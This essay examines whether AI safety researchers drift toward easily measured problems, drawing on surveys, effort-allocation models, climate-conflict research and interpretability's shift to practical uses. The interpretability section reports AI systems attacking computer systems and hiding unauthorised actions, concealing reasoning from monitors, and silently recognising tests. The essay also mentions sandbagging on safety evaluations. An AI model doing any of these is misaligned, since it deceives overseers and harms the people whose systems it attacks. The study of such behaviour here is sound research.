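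### Can a track record settle it?

Forecasts for 2100 can't be graded yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

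The specialists were less wrong about AI and more worried about it. Across all the questions with known answers, however, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the specialists' better record on AI is weak grounds for trusting their view of the risk.

Accuracy may still matter despite this result. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so there was little difference in skill to correlate with anything. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Predicting how quickly AI will improve is also a different task from predicting what a much more capable AI would do. For now, a funder can't choose between risk forecasts of 0.1% and 20% by checking which forecasters were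 right about mathematics competitions.

### Do skeptics know less about AI safety?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a wider range of AI researchers. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. About 10% responded, and the final sample was 111.

Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Some people held beliefs from both clusters, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and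 43% agreed that the risks were overstated.

Respondents who knew more of the safety literature were more concerned. Field asked about *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. He found that 63% of respondents had either never heard the term or only heard of it. Among people who knew the term *scalable oversight* at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

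Field thinks some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, explaining it should make people more concerned. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the first few arguments unconvincing may never reach the specialized vocabulary. People can also reject the idea that AI will want to preserve itself even if they don't know the technical term for it.

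The evidence is slightly against Field's interpretation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, including warnings about advanced AI and an ordinary news article, and found no statistically significant change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, however. The 2023 project was a better one because the skeptics spent 80 hours in it, and their risk estimates changed by 0.02 percentage points.

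Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents to Field's survey, or about ten people. Their average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so perhaps only seven answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Field's results are therefore mainly about how other AI researchers regard safety. Streetlight accusations within AI safety, by contrast, involve people who already know the vocabulary and agree that the risk is serious.

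### Agreeing on the total and disagreeing on the route

Researchers can agree on the overall probability of catastrophe and still disagree about which risks are largest. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. One attributes 8 of those 10 percentage points to people using AI to build weapons, an ability that developers can test for, and 2 to AI systems that deceive their testers. The other attributes 2 to weapons and 8 to deception. They would give the same answer in a survey of total risk, but their shares match those of the optimist and the pessimist in the two-area model, so they would want to divide effort very differently.

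A third researcher puts the total at 1%, with 0.8 points from weapons and 0.2 from deception. In a survey, she would appear to disagree sharply with the other two, but she would divide the field's effort the same way as the first researcher, because they attribute the same share of the total risk to each source. Her low total is a reason to spend less on AI safety overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute observed that members within each group in its 2023 project disagreed about which dangers were most likely. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about AI catastrophe was that rogue AI would cause it, and that the real concern was slow damage such as growing inequality and the spread of fake news.

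A single number also doesn't show how much of an estimate is guesswork. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star, and three more might have one. You could reasonably put your confidence that a star will come up at one in six, counting only the known star, or your confidence that a star *could* come up at four in six, counting the possible ones too. Alternatives to ordinary probability keep both figures, the first as *belief* and the second as *plausibility*.

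The same method could describe an area's share of the risk. Suppose the evidence supports assigning 20% of the risk to the measurable area and 20% to the hard one, but doesn't show how to divide the other 60%. The hard area's share could then be anything from 20% to 80%. The optimist assigns the remaining 60% to the measurable area and the pessimist assigns it to the hard one, and both views are consistent with the evidence.

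To support a streetlight accusation, a survey would have to measure how much one more unit of effort in each area would reduce the total risk. This requires the same person to estimate both the importance and the tractability of the two areas. None of these surveys measures this, but two later ones come closer by asking about specific risks and kinds of research.

### Ranking 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the closest thing to a measured ranking of AI risks. Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more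 than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably severe damage to something like democracy.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were nearly tied, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from each, first if nobody takes additional measures against AI risks and then if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective ones.

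| Risk | No new measures | 95% confidence interval | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

All five confidence intervals overlap, so another group of experts could easily have ranked these risks differently. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the ranking compares the opinions of partly different groups, with 34 to 163 ratings per risk. If specialists in each subject think their own subject is unusually dangerous, every risk will look large, and the experts did give 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

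The forecasting panel's answers give some reason to suspect this. Its median expert put the chance of a harm event by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance of an event by 2031 from any kind of AI risk, where an event means only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave each of four single risks a higher chance than that. Part of the difference may be that they also counted political and social damage, which the panel's question left out.

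In one question, Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to choose, from the whole list, the three risks that worried them most. Of the experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose concentration of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leading risk received about twice that share, but almost three quarters of the experts did not choose it.

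Saeri and colleagues found that most experts expected substantial harm but disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Experts found it harder to agree on risks with no historical record, including misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, than on cybercrime, which has a record they can start from. They therefore disagree most about many of the risks that a pessimist considers most important, and more rounds of the same procedure would probably not change that.

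The categories don't match the division between measurable and hard problems either. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from criminals, misaligned systems and malfunctions. An optimist could rate it highly because developers can test whether a model helps with weapons, and a pessimist could do so because a model might hide what it can do, so a high rating doesn't support either view.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was, and the last column of the table is an imperfect substitute. In the experts' estimates, practical measures reduced the risk from developers' competition by more than half and the risk from concentrated power by only about two fifths. But the experts may have had different measures in mind, and the larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting points. The figures also cover everything companies and governments might do, including passing laws,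 so they can't show what another research team would achieve.

### Rating the research itself

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did ask about tractability. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. For importance, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. For tractability, they rated whether another $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's promise.

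Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harmful behavior, and theoretical work on machine learning came last. An optimist might take this as support for their view, but a pessimist would point to the word "measurable" in the definition of tractability. An area where nobody can tell whether a project has succeeded scores low, even if the project would greatly reduce the risk. The two-year limit also counts against theories that take decades to develop. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term and expensive research at a disadvantage.

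The ratings include both problems in Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob. Eight people gave eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice abandoned, an average of 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Ten people gave debate, which Bob continued to study, 4.10 and 3.50. The overall scores were almost the same, at 13.8 out of 25 for eliciting latent knowledge and 14.4 for debate. These specialists thus did not share Wentworth's confidence that one was the real problem and the other a distraction, although with so few raters a single person could have reversed the order of the scores.

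Raters agreed much more in some areas than in others. Sixteen people rated the importance of work on detecting hidden abilities in AI models, and their ratings had a variance of 0.38. For tracing the circuits inside a model, a branch of interpretability, seven people's importance ratings had a variance of 2.95. Ratings spread evenly over the five possible answers would have a variance of about 2, so these seven were closer to splitting into opposing groups. All seven considered interpretability part of their own expertise. The four areas with the most agreement after hidden abilities also concerned evaluation, monitoring or security. However, people chose which areas to rate, and those who work on evaluations may be more inclined to value them.

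Even with more respondents, the scores would not show how much risk work in each area would remove, which an accuser needs to know. Someone could give a 5 for importance both to an area that would prevent 200 deaths and to one that would prevent human extinction, because both are above the threshold for severe harm. Respondents could also strongly agree that $10 million would bring progress without estimating how much of the risk it would remove. Only three people rated the importance of evaluations for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the second-highest area, while eight rated eliciting latent knowledge. The published averages do not show whether anyone rated both.

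## How can a bias toward the measurable be told apart from a different view of the risk?

Suppose two researchers advise a funder on how to divide a field's 100 units of effort, and both recommend about 75 for the measurable area M and 25 for the hard area H. One is the optimist from the two-area model, who thinks 80% of the risk lies in M. The other agrees with the pessimist that only 20% lies there, but favors M because he enjoys work whose results he can count. Only the second researcher is biased, but the funder can't tell that from their recommendations, which are the same.

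### Why the split does not reveal the bias

Let b be the factor by which the second researcher overweights M. He then recommends the split that maximizes

b × 0.2 × (1 − exp(−0.04 x_M)) + 0.8 × (1 − exp(−0.01 x_H))

The split depends only on the ratio between the two areas' weights. The optimist's ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The biased pessimist's ratio is 0.2b / 0.8, or b/4. These are equal when b is 16, so a pessimist who gives measurable work 16 times its due weight will choose the same split as an unbiased optimist.

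The same split also fits other beliefs about the risk, with different values of b. If someone puts half the risk in each area, b is only 4. If they put 95% of the risk in M, b is about 0.2, which means they are biased toward the hard area even though they give it only a quarter of the effort.

Watching the two researchers for longer would not help. Their weights have the same ratio, so they would keep agreeing even if the budget doubled or H became easier.

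*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a much more general result about whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. In its framework, behavior comes from a *reward function*, which describes what a person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

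It may seem that an observer could just choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Perhaps a researcher who spends 75 units on M wants to spend exactly that much there, for its own sake, and carries out her wish perfectly. Perhaps she wants nothing at all and does this anyway. Or perhaps she wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. A realistic account, in which she cares about safety but is sometimes tempted by quick results, is more complicated than any of these. (The argument assumes a "reasonable" computer language for measuring simplicity, and nobody has settled what counts as one.)

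An observer therefore needs some assumptions that can't come from behavior alone. People make such assumptions all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. It helps someone accusing a researcher of bias to assume that she wants to reduce the risk and mostly means what she says about it. The accuser can then ask her how she sees the risk.

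### Asking people what they expect

Economists face the same problem, because a choice depends on what people expect as well as what they want. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people like fairness.

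Suppose a selfish proposer has $10 to divide and thinks the chance of acceptance equals the share he offers. If he offers $5, he has a 50% chance of keeping $5, which is worth $2.50 on average. If he offers $4, he has a 40% chance of keeping $6, which is worth $2.40. He does best by offering half, as a fair-minded person might. Manski works through six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations, and four of the six offer an even split.

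Another of his examples closely resembles a mistaken streetlight accusation. Economists who study why young people go to college have usually guessed what those people expect to earn. If students ignore their own ability when forming these expectations, but an economist assumes they take it into account, the economist may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, a pessimist who assumes that everyone shares his view of the risk may conclude from the optimist's work that she doesn't care about the risk.

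Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. For AI safety, this would mean asking researchers what share of the risk lies in each area and how much of it another unit of effort would remove. He also suggests letting people give a range when they are unsure. A researcher who can say only that M holds between 20% and 80% of the risk could defend giving it anything from 20 to 75 units. A survey that forced her to name one figure could therefore make her look biased when she was only uncertain.

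There are at least five ways to look for the bias using evidence beyond the split itself. No published study appears to have fully applied any of them to AI safety researchers, although a few surveys have collected some of the data needed.

### Compare a researcher's stated ranking with their work

This test requires knowing how the same person ranks the risks, how tractable they think each area is, and how they divide their effort. If a researcher puts 20% of the risk in M, accepts the model's figures for tractability, and still wants the field to spend 75 units there, we can calculate the factor of 16 directly from their answers.

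What the pessimist chooses to work on is weaker evidence than what he recommends for the field. At a 75/25 split, his figures imply that another unit would remove 16 times as much risk in H as in M, but he could still justify working on M if he were more than 16 times as good at it as at H.

In their expert survey, O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate the importance and tractability of research areas, but not how they divided their own effort. Most of the first people invited had written papers that the survey used as examples of each area, and respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favored their own areas. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues read this as a strong signal for funders, but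 people who overrated their own work would have given the same answers.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. They were most excited about interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and least excited about theoretical approaches. Yet they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio suspected that the researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because progress there felt more "direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious" in the short term.

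That would be measurability bias, but the survey did not test for it. Respondents were asked how promising each direction was, and both the optimist and the biased pessimist would call M promising. Someone can also consistently prefer evaluations while doubting that the field will succeed, because they may think that even the best available option will probably fail. AE Studio also has a stake in the question, because it pursues neglected approaches that it says would mostly fall into the unpopular theoretical group.

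Even with complete data, a researcher could pass this test because his views have shifted to fit his work. A poll by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, shows how researchers' views can match their work. It asked whether, at the margin, work on *s-risks* (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the general respondents averaged −1.2, while a panel of 14 researchers, most of whom focused on s-risks, averaged +1.2.

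The panelists may have chosen their work because of their views, or formed those views by doing it. Either way, they had not picked something easy to measure. Respondents complained that s-risk research lacks clear feedback and that it is hard to say what progress would look like. People can also be attached to work that is hard to measure, so a match between their rankings and their work is not a sign of measurability bias in particular.

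A better version of the test would be to ask newcomers to rank the risks before they choose an area, and again a few years later. The second round would have to include people who had left the field, because otherwise the departure of those who got no results could look like a change of mind.

### Ask what they would do if the results were hard to measure

Suppose work on M reduced risk exactly as fast as before, but nobody could see the benefit for ten years. The unbiased optimist would still give it 75 units, while the biased pessimist would give it only 20 because he would no longer have a reason to overweight it. In principle, we could tell them apart perfectly from these allocations, without asking either of them where the risk lies.

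Measurement often speeds up research because people find out sooner which ideas work. A researcher may therefore assume that hiding the results would slow the work down, which makes her answer hard to interpret even if she is unbiased. If the optimist thinks M's rate would fall by half, she should put all 100 units into it, because the work would take longer to finish. If she thinks it would fall to a fortieth, she should give it only 8. Someone who says "I would leave" may be admitting to a bias or may just be making a reasonable guess about how much harder the work would get.

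Spelling out the assumption would help only partly. Weber's *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* points out that any scenario a researcher describes will be incomplete, because real decisions depend on so much context. Respondents fill in the rest themselves. A survey could reduce this problem by also asking respondents how much risk they thought the work would remove in each version of the scenario.

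A survey could also divide respondents at random. Half would consider a project with publishable results every year, and the other half a project with the same expected benefit but no publishable results for a decade. Random assignment would make the two groups' views of the risk similar on average, so a large difference in enthusiasm would be hard to attribute to those views. The experiments on charitable giving worked in a similar way, by changing how easily people could evaluate a charity's effectiveness. But this design would reveal a bias in the group without identifying who has it, and people may choose differently in a survey than they would in their careers.

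### Ask whether they would change course if the other side were right

An accuser could ask the optimist to suppose that 80% of the risk lies in H. If her work follows from her beliefs, she should say she would cut M from 75 units to 20. The biased pessimist already believes that 80% of the risk lies in H and still wants 75 units for M, so if he answers honestly, his recommendation will not change. The question is useful even if he has been claiming to be an optimist, because he has to explain why the beliefs he claims to hold make no difference to what he does.

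But refusing to move doesn't prove bias. In the model, someone who thought H was ten times harder than the pessimist does would still give M 59 units after accepting his view of where the risk lies. She might also expect work on M to produce tools that help with H. The accuser therefore has to ask how tractable the problems are and how useful work on M would be for H. A researcher who wants to keep working on M can always find a justification on those grounds, as Carol would in Wentworth's story.

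It is easy to say "yes, I would switch", so it would be more convincing to watch what researchers do when evidence changes their threat model. Jha and colleagues propose an experiment that could provide an opportunity. It would test whether improving models' *situational awareness*, or knowledge of their own circumstances, also makes them better at *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Better awareness might prevent some harms from incompetence, so people who worry mostly about those harms have reason to work on it.

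If the experiment found a strong link, some of those people might conclude that their work helps models deceive their overseers. An unbiased researcher who accepted this should change projects or explain why the benefits still outweigh the harm. Many would probably dispute the result, which would be evidence of bias only if they held it to a stricter standard than results they liked. Jha and colleagues also think that researchers need to understand the underlying disagreements before they can judge whether an experiment measures them. A study that counted every unconvinced researcher as biased would not have examined why they disagreed.

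### Watch what happens when a new tool makes an area easier

Tools change how easy an area is without necessarily changing how much of the risk it holds. Suppose a new one doubles M's rate from 0.04 to 0.08, so that each unit of effort removes about 8% of the remaining risk in M instead of 4%. The optimist finds her new split by setting the returns in the two areas equal:

0.08 × 0.8 × exp(−0.08 x_M) = 0.01 × 0.2 × exp(−0.01 x_H)

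Replacing x_H with 100 − x_M and taking logarithms gives ln 32 = 0.09 x_M − 1, so x_M is about 50. She moves 25 units from M to H after M becomes easier, because 50 units now remove 98% of the risk in M, whereas 75 used to remove 95%. The extra units in H increase the share of its risk that she removes from 22% to 40%.

Someone rewarded for each result has the opposite incentive. If a month on M used to produce two papers and now produces four, while a month on H still produces one, M becomes more attractive and he may spend more time on it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls research *technology-push* when it starts from a tool and looks for problems to use it on, and *demand-pull* when it starts from what people need. The paper argues that most use of AI in science is currently technology-push, and that machine learning narrows the range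 of problems scientists study because it works best where data is plentiful and in a convenient form. It cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers as evidence of this narrowing.

So a tool that makes an area easier, followed by a rush into that area, might look like good evidence of bias. But the biased pessimist from the start of this section would not join the rush:

| Researcher | Units for M before the tool | Units for M after it |
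|---|---|---|
| Unbiased optimist | 75 | 50 |
| Pessimist who always gives M 16 times its due weight | 75 | 50 |
| Unbiased pessimist | 20 | 19 |

He overvalues measurable work by the same factor whatever the tool does, so he makes the same cut as the optimist. The test can only detect a bias that grows a lot as results become easier to get. If the factor doubled from 16 to 32, he would still cut M to 57 units. It would have to rise to about 164 for him to keep M at 75 units.

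The test can also produce false alarms. If M starts out hard enough, an unbiased person should respond to a better tool by doing more work there. If the tool had raised M's rate from 0.02 to 0.04, the unbiased pessimist would have doubled his effort in M from 10 units to 20. Anyone using this test therefore needs to know how productive the area was before the tool arrived and how much the tool improved it. For the same reason, Hao and colleagues' evidence about science in general can't settle whether the crowding was a mistake.

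The release of chatbots to the public made AI models easier to study but also created new risks, so safety problems became more important and easier to study at the same time. A clearer test would be a tool that made an old problem easier to study without making it more dangerous.

Even then, a new tool might change researchers' beliefs along with their work. The paper on AI scientists describes the *McNamara fallacy*, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure, disregard what they can't quantify, presume it is unimportant and finally declare that it doesn't exist. By the last two steps, people have changed their view of the risk. Their work would then match their stated ranking, and only a record of what they believed before the tool arrived would show that their beliefs had changed.

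### Compare short funding with long funding

Several people in the 2024 dispute blamed short grants for pushing researchers toward visible results. A funder could test this by randomly assigning one-year or five-year grants to 100 similar applicants. If 80% of those with short grants worked on easily measured problems, compared with 50% of those with long ones, the difference would probably be due to grant length, since random assignment would have made the two groups' views of the risk roughly alike.

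Without a lottery, the comparison is much weaker. People who want to develop a theory are more likely to apply for long grants, and funders who offer long grants may prefer theory. A difference between the groups could then reflect a real disagreement about the risk, with funders on each side supporting researchers who share their view.

A lottery would not show that the individual researchers were biased, either. Someone with a one-year grant has good reason to avoid a ten-year problem, however important she thinks it is, because she would probably have to abandon it. Any mistake would be the funder's. That would still be useful to know, because the length of a grant is easier to change than what a researcher enjoys.

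The result also wouldn't show which group had chosen better. People with five years of funding are freer to work on hard problems, but they can also go longer without finding out that an approach is hopeless. If the optimist is right about the risk, the group with 80% of its people on M is closer to the best split. Nobody seems to have tried this experiment in AI safety, where the evidence so far consists of personal accounts.

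### How climate researchers tested a similar charge

Researchers who study climate change and armed conflict have gone further toward testing a streetlight accusation than anyone in AI safety has. Their advantage was that they could compare places and had separate measures of how much each place needed study and how convenient it was to study.

*The Streetlight Effect in Climate-Conflict Research on Africa* (Hendrix, 2017) uses Google Scholar searches to compare how much research attention African countries receive. Larger countries and more populous ones received more attention, but countries more exposed to climate change or less able to adapt to it did not. Former British colonies and countries with strong civil liberties also received more. These are places where a researcher can usually work in English, find good records and travel without much interference.

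In a separate analysis of conflict, Hendrix searched one leading journal. Tanzania, a former British colony with 61 battle deaths between 1989 and 2015, had received almost as much attention as Somalia, where the toll was almost 700 times higher. He estimated that former British colonies received about 73% more attention than other countries, after accounting for the amount of conflict in them. He would have expected roughly the same increase if a country's death toll had risen from 1,000 to 60,000.

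He also raised the obvious objection that most conflicts have little to do with the environment, and those that do might be more common in former British colonies. Researchers would then be looking in the right places. He knew of no systematic research supporting this idea, but an optimist in AI safety would offer the same kind of alternative explanation.

Courtland Adams, Tobias Ide and two colleagues then examined research on countries around the world. According to their summary for Climate Diplomacy, they screened 124 journal articles published between 1990 and 2017 and again found that former British colonies appeared more often. The articles also concentrated on countries with many battle deaths, and none of the ten countries mentioned most was among the ten most exposed to climate change. Adams and colleagues concluded that the literature overstated the link between climate and conflict.

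Other researchers objected strongly to this conclusion. Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepted that the choice of cases was biased but denied that this was a reason to lower the estimated effect of climate on conflict. He argued that more representative cases might show a weaker link or a stronger one, and that to expect a weaker one is to assume what the critics needed to prove. He also noted that two of the studies they had criticized for their choice of cases had found little or no effect of climate, so they could hardly have exaggerated it. Ide, Barnett and Detges (2018) answered him in the same journal, in *Reply to 'Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate–conflict claims'*.

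Levy's point applies to AI safety. If someone proved that researchers study M because it is convenient, that would show that the amount of work on M is poor evidence of M's importance. But nobody would have learned anything new about H, so there would be no new reason to think H is more dangerous.

Solomon Hsiang, who had led an influential analysis of the link, complained that the critics had invented a "bias boogeyman" without showing that any earlier researcher had made an error. Hendrix, in *The Sophomore Curse*, thought this was too harsh, though he had peer reviewed the study and so was not neutral. He argued that even if individual studies are excellent and done in good faith, the field as a whole can still learn too little about places that are inconvenient to study. He thought the pattern arose because researchers go where they speak the language and feel safe. He saw no need for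 a more sinister explanation and was skeptical that the pattern served a colonial agenda.

Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019), in *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, later used a broader measure of attention and found that researchers did pay more attention to countries more exposed to climate change. They found weaker evidence that researchers favored countries with more conflict, and suggested that some extra attention to such countries might be warranted. But the evidence for a streetlight effect was even stronger than before. Former British colonies still received more attention, as did countries of more general interest to scholars, measured partly by their number of World Heritage Sites.

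Researchers appear to respond to both need and convenience, though how much they appear to respond to need depends on the counting method. The finding about convenience is more consistent, since it appeared in all three studies. However, two of the studies share an author, and all three counted how often publications mention a country.

Convenience could still be a good reason to study a place. If a study in Kenya costs half as much as one in Burundi, researchers can do twice as many, which is worthwhile if the lessons apply in both countries. Hendrix doubts that they do, because policies that work in relatively peaceful countries may fail in less stable ones. Optimists and pessimists disagree in much the same way about whether lessons from today's AI models will apply to more powerful ones.

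### Could the same method work for AI safety?

Counts of AI safety papers provide only part of the evidence this method needs. *Whose Safety?* finds that nearly 94% of safety papers use automated metrics. This figure describes how researchers work, but it doesn't separately measure how much each problem needs study. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose ease of making progress as one cause of neglect, but they leave testing the influence of their proposed causes to future research.

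The hardest part would be measuring need. Climate researchers could use an index of physical exposure that did not depend on what conflict researchers thought. The closest thing in AI safety is expert opinion, but experts disagree about risk, and the test is supposed to set that disagreement aside. Researchers could run the comparison twice, ranking the problems first by optimists' estimates and then by pessimists'. If convenience predicted effort under both rankings, a different view of the risk would be a poor explanation. If it did so only under the pessimists' ranking, the test would not settle whether the cause was bias or a different view of the risk.

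Convenience would be easier to measure, but the measure must not also reflect importance. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that a lack of datasets and benchmarks can put some problems out of reach for academic researchers, so the number of public benchmarks might serve as a measure. However, people build benchmarks for problems they consider important, so importance would look like convenience. British colonial history doesn't have this flaw, because Britain's reasons for colonizing Kenya had nothing to do with studying its climate. A good test in AI safety would need a measure that is similarly unrelated to the research, such as the number of benchmarks that people had built for other purposes before anyone thought of using them to study safety.

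## Is interpretability's turn to practical uses a case of searching under the streetlight?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them many times before producing the next word. Anyone with the model can see these numbers, but they mean nothing to a human reader. The most ambitious goal of interpretability research has been to break a whole model into parts that people understand and describe how those parts produce its behavior.

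On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had moved away from this goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had shifted toward research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A critic could accuse the team of leaving a hard problem for easier ones that bring quick results.

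### The reasons Anthropic's team gave

Most of Lindsey's reasons concern changes in the models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability researchers are well placed to help.

Overseers have also relied on reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, overseers will have to examine the models' activations.

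Ease was also a factor. Lindsey said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. The researchers train two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not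 mention this. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

By its own account, Anthropic's team turned to practical work partly because it was easier, which is the third part of a streetlight accusation. But Lindsey also gave reasons to think the practical work had become more important, and the team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

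### Was the earlier work under a streetlight too?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed that each project pursue a goal that matters for the safety of very powerful AI and measure progress toward it with a *proxy task*, a test on today's models. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first.

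They had reached this view partly because they were disappointed with *sparse autoencoders*. These tools rewrite each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, in the hope that each pattern stands for a concept people can recognize. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress largely by how closely the patterns reproduced the original activations. The match improved, but nobody knew how close it had to be or what a closer match would make possible.

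Nanda and colleagues learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a detector built from the patterns sparse autoencoders find would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not known to look for, such as a goal that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the tools were useful but did not deserve so much of the field's effort.

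This is close to a streetlight accusation against the ambitious program, made by people who had worked on it. They had spent months improving a number that was easy to compute but hard to interpret. They also noticed that interpretability researchers, including themselves, were biased toward exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. If they are right, the shift to practical work went against what many researchers enjoy.

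Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team published a defense of full understanding, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that ambitious work also has good measures of progress. Researchers can, for instance, disable everything in a model except the parts that supposedly explain a behavior and check whether the behavior survives. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behavior involved more than two dozen components with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team could explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in new models trained to be easier to interpret.

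Gao admitted that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests he knew of, so researchers use weaker ones. They have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because a result that passes one may look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier test. Ambitious researchers can therefore also drift toward whatever scores well, even while working on a problem most people would call hard. Gao wanted the field to give more credit for rigor.

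The division of effort doesn't clearly support an accusation either. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, and that reverse engineering, the ambitious kind, had 100 to 200. The estimates are rough and the groups overlap, with work by Nanda and Lindsey listed under both. Still, they suggest that practical work was the smaller area when Nanda and colleagues urged more people to join it.

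Their argument was about what one additional researcher should work on, so it gets weaker as more people follow the advice. Anthropic's shift has moved more effort to practical uses, but other lines of work still attract interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's interpretability research during talks about acquiring or partnering with the startup Goodfire.

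### Would ten times more time change the answer?

Gao and Wentworth had discussed interpretability in 2024, in the comments on Wentworth's essay. Gao compared it with GPT-2. When that model came out, nobody could tell whether its short stories were a first step toward general intelligence or an amusement that people would soon forget. He thought it was similarly unclear whether interpretability would become the approach that works or turn out to be a dead end.

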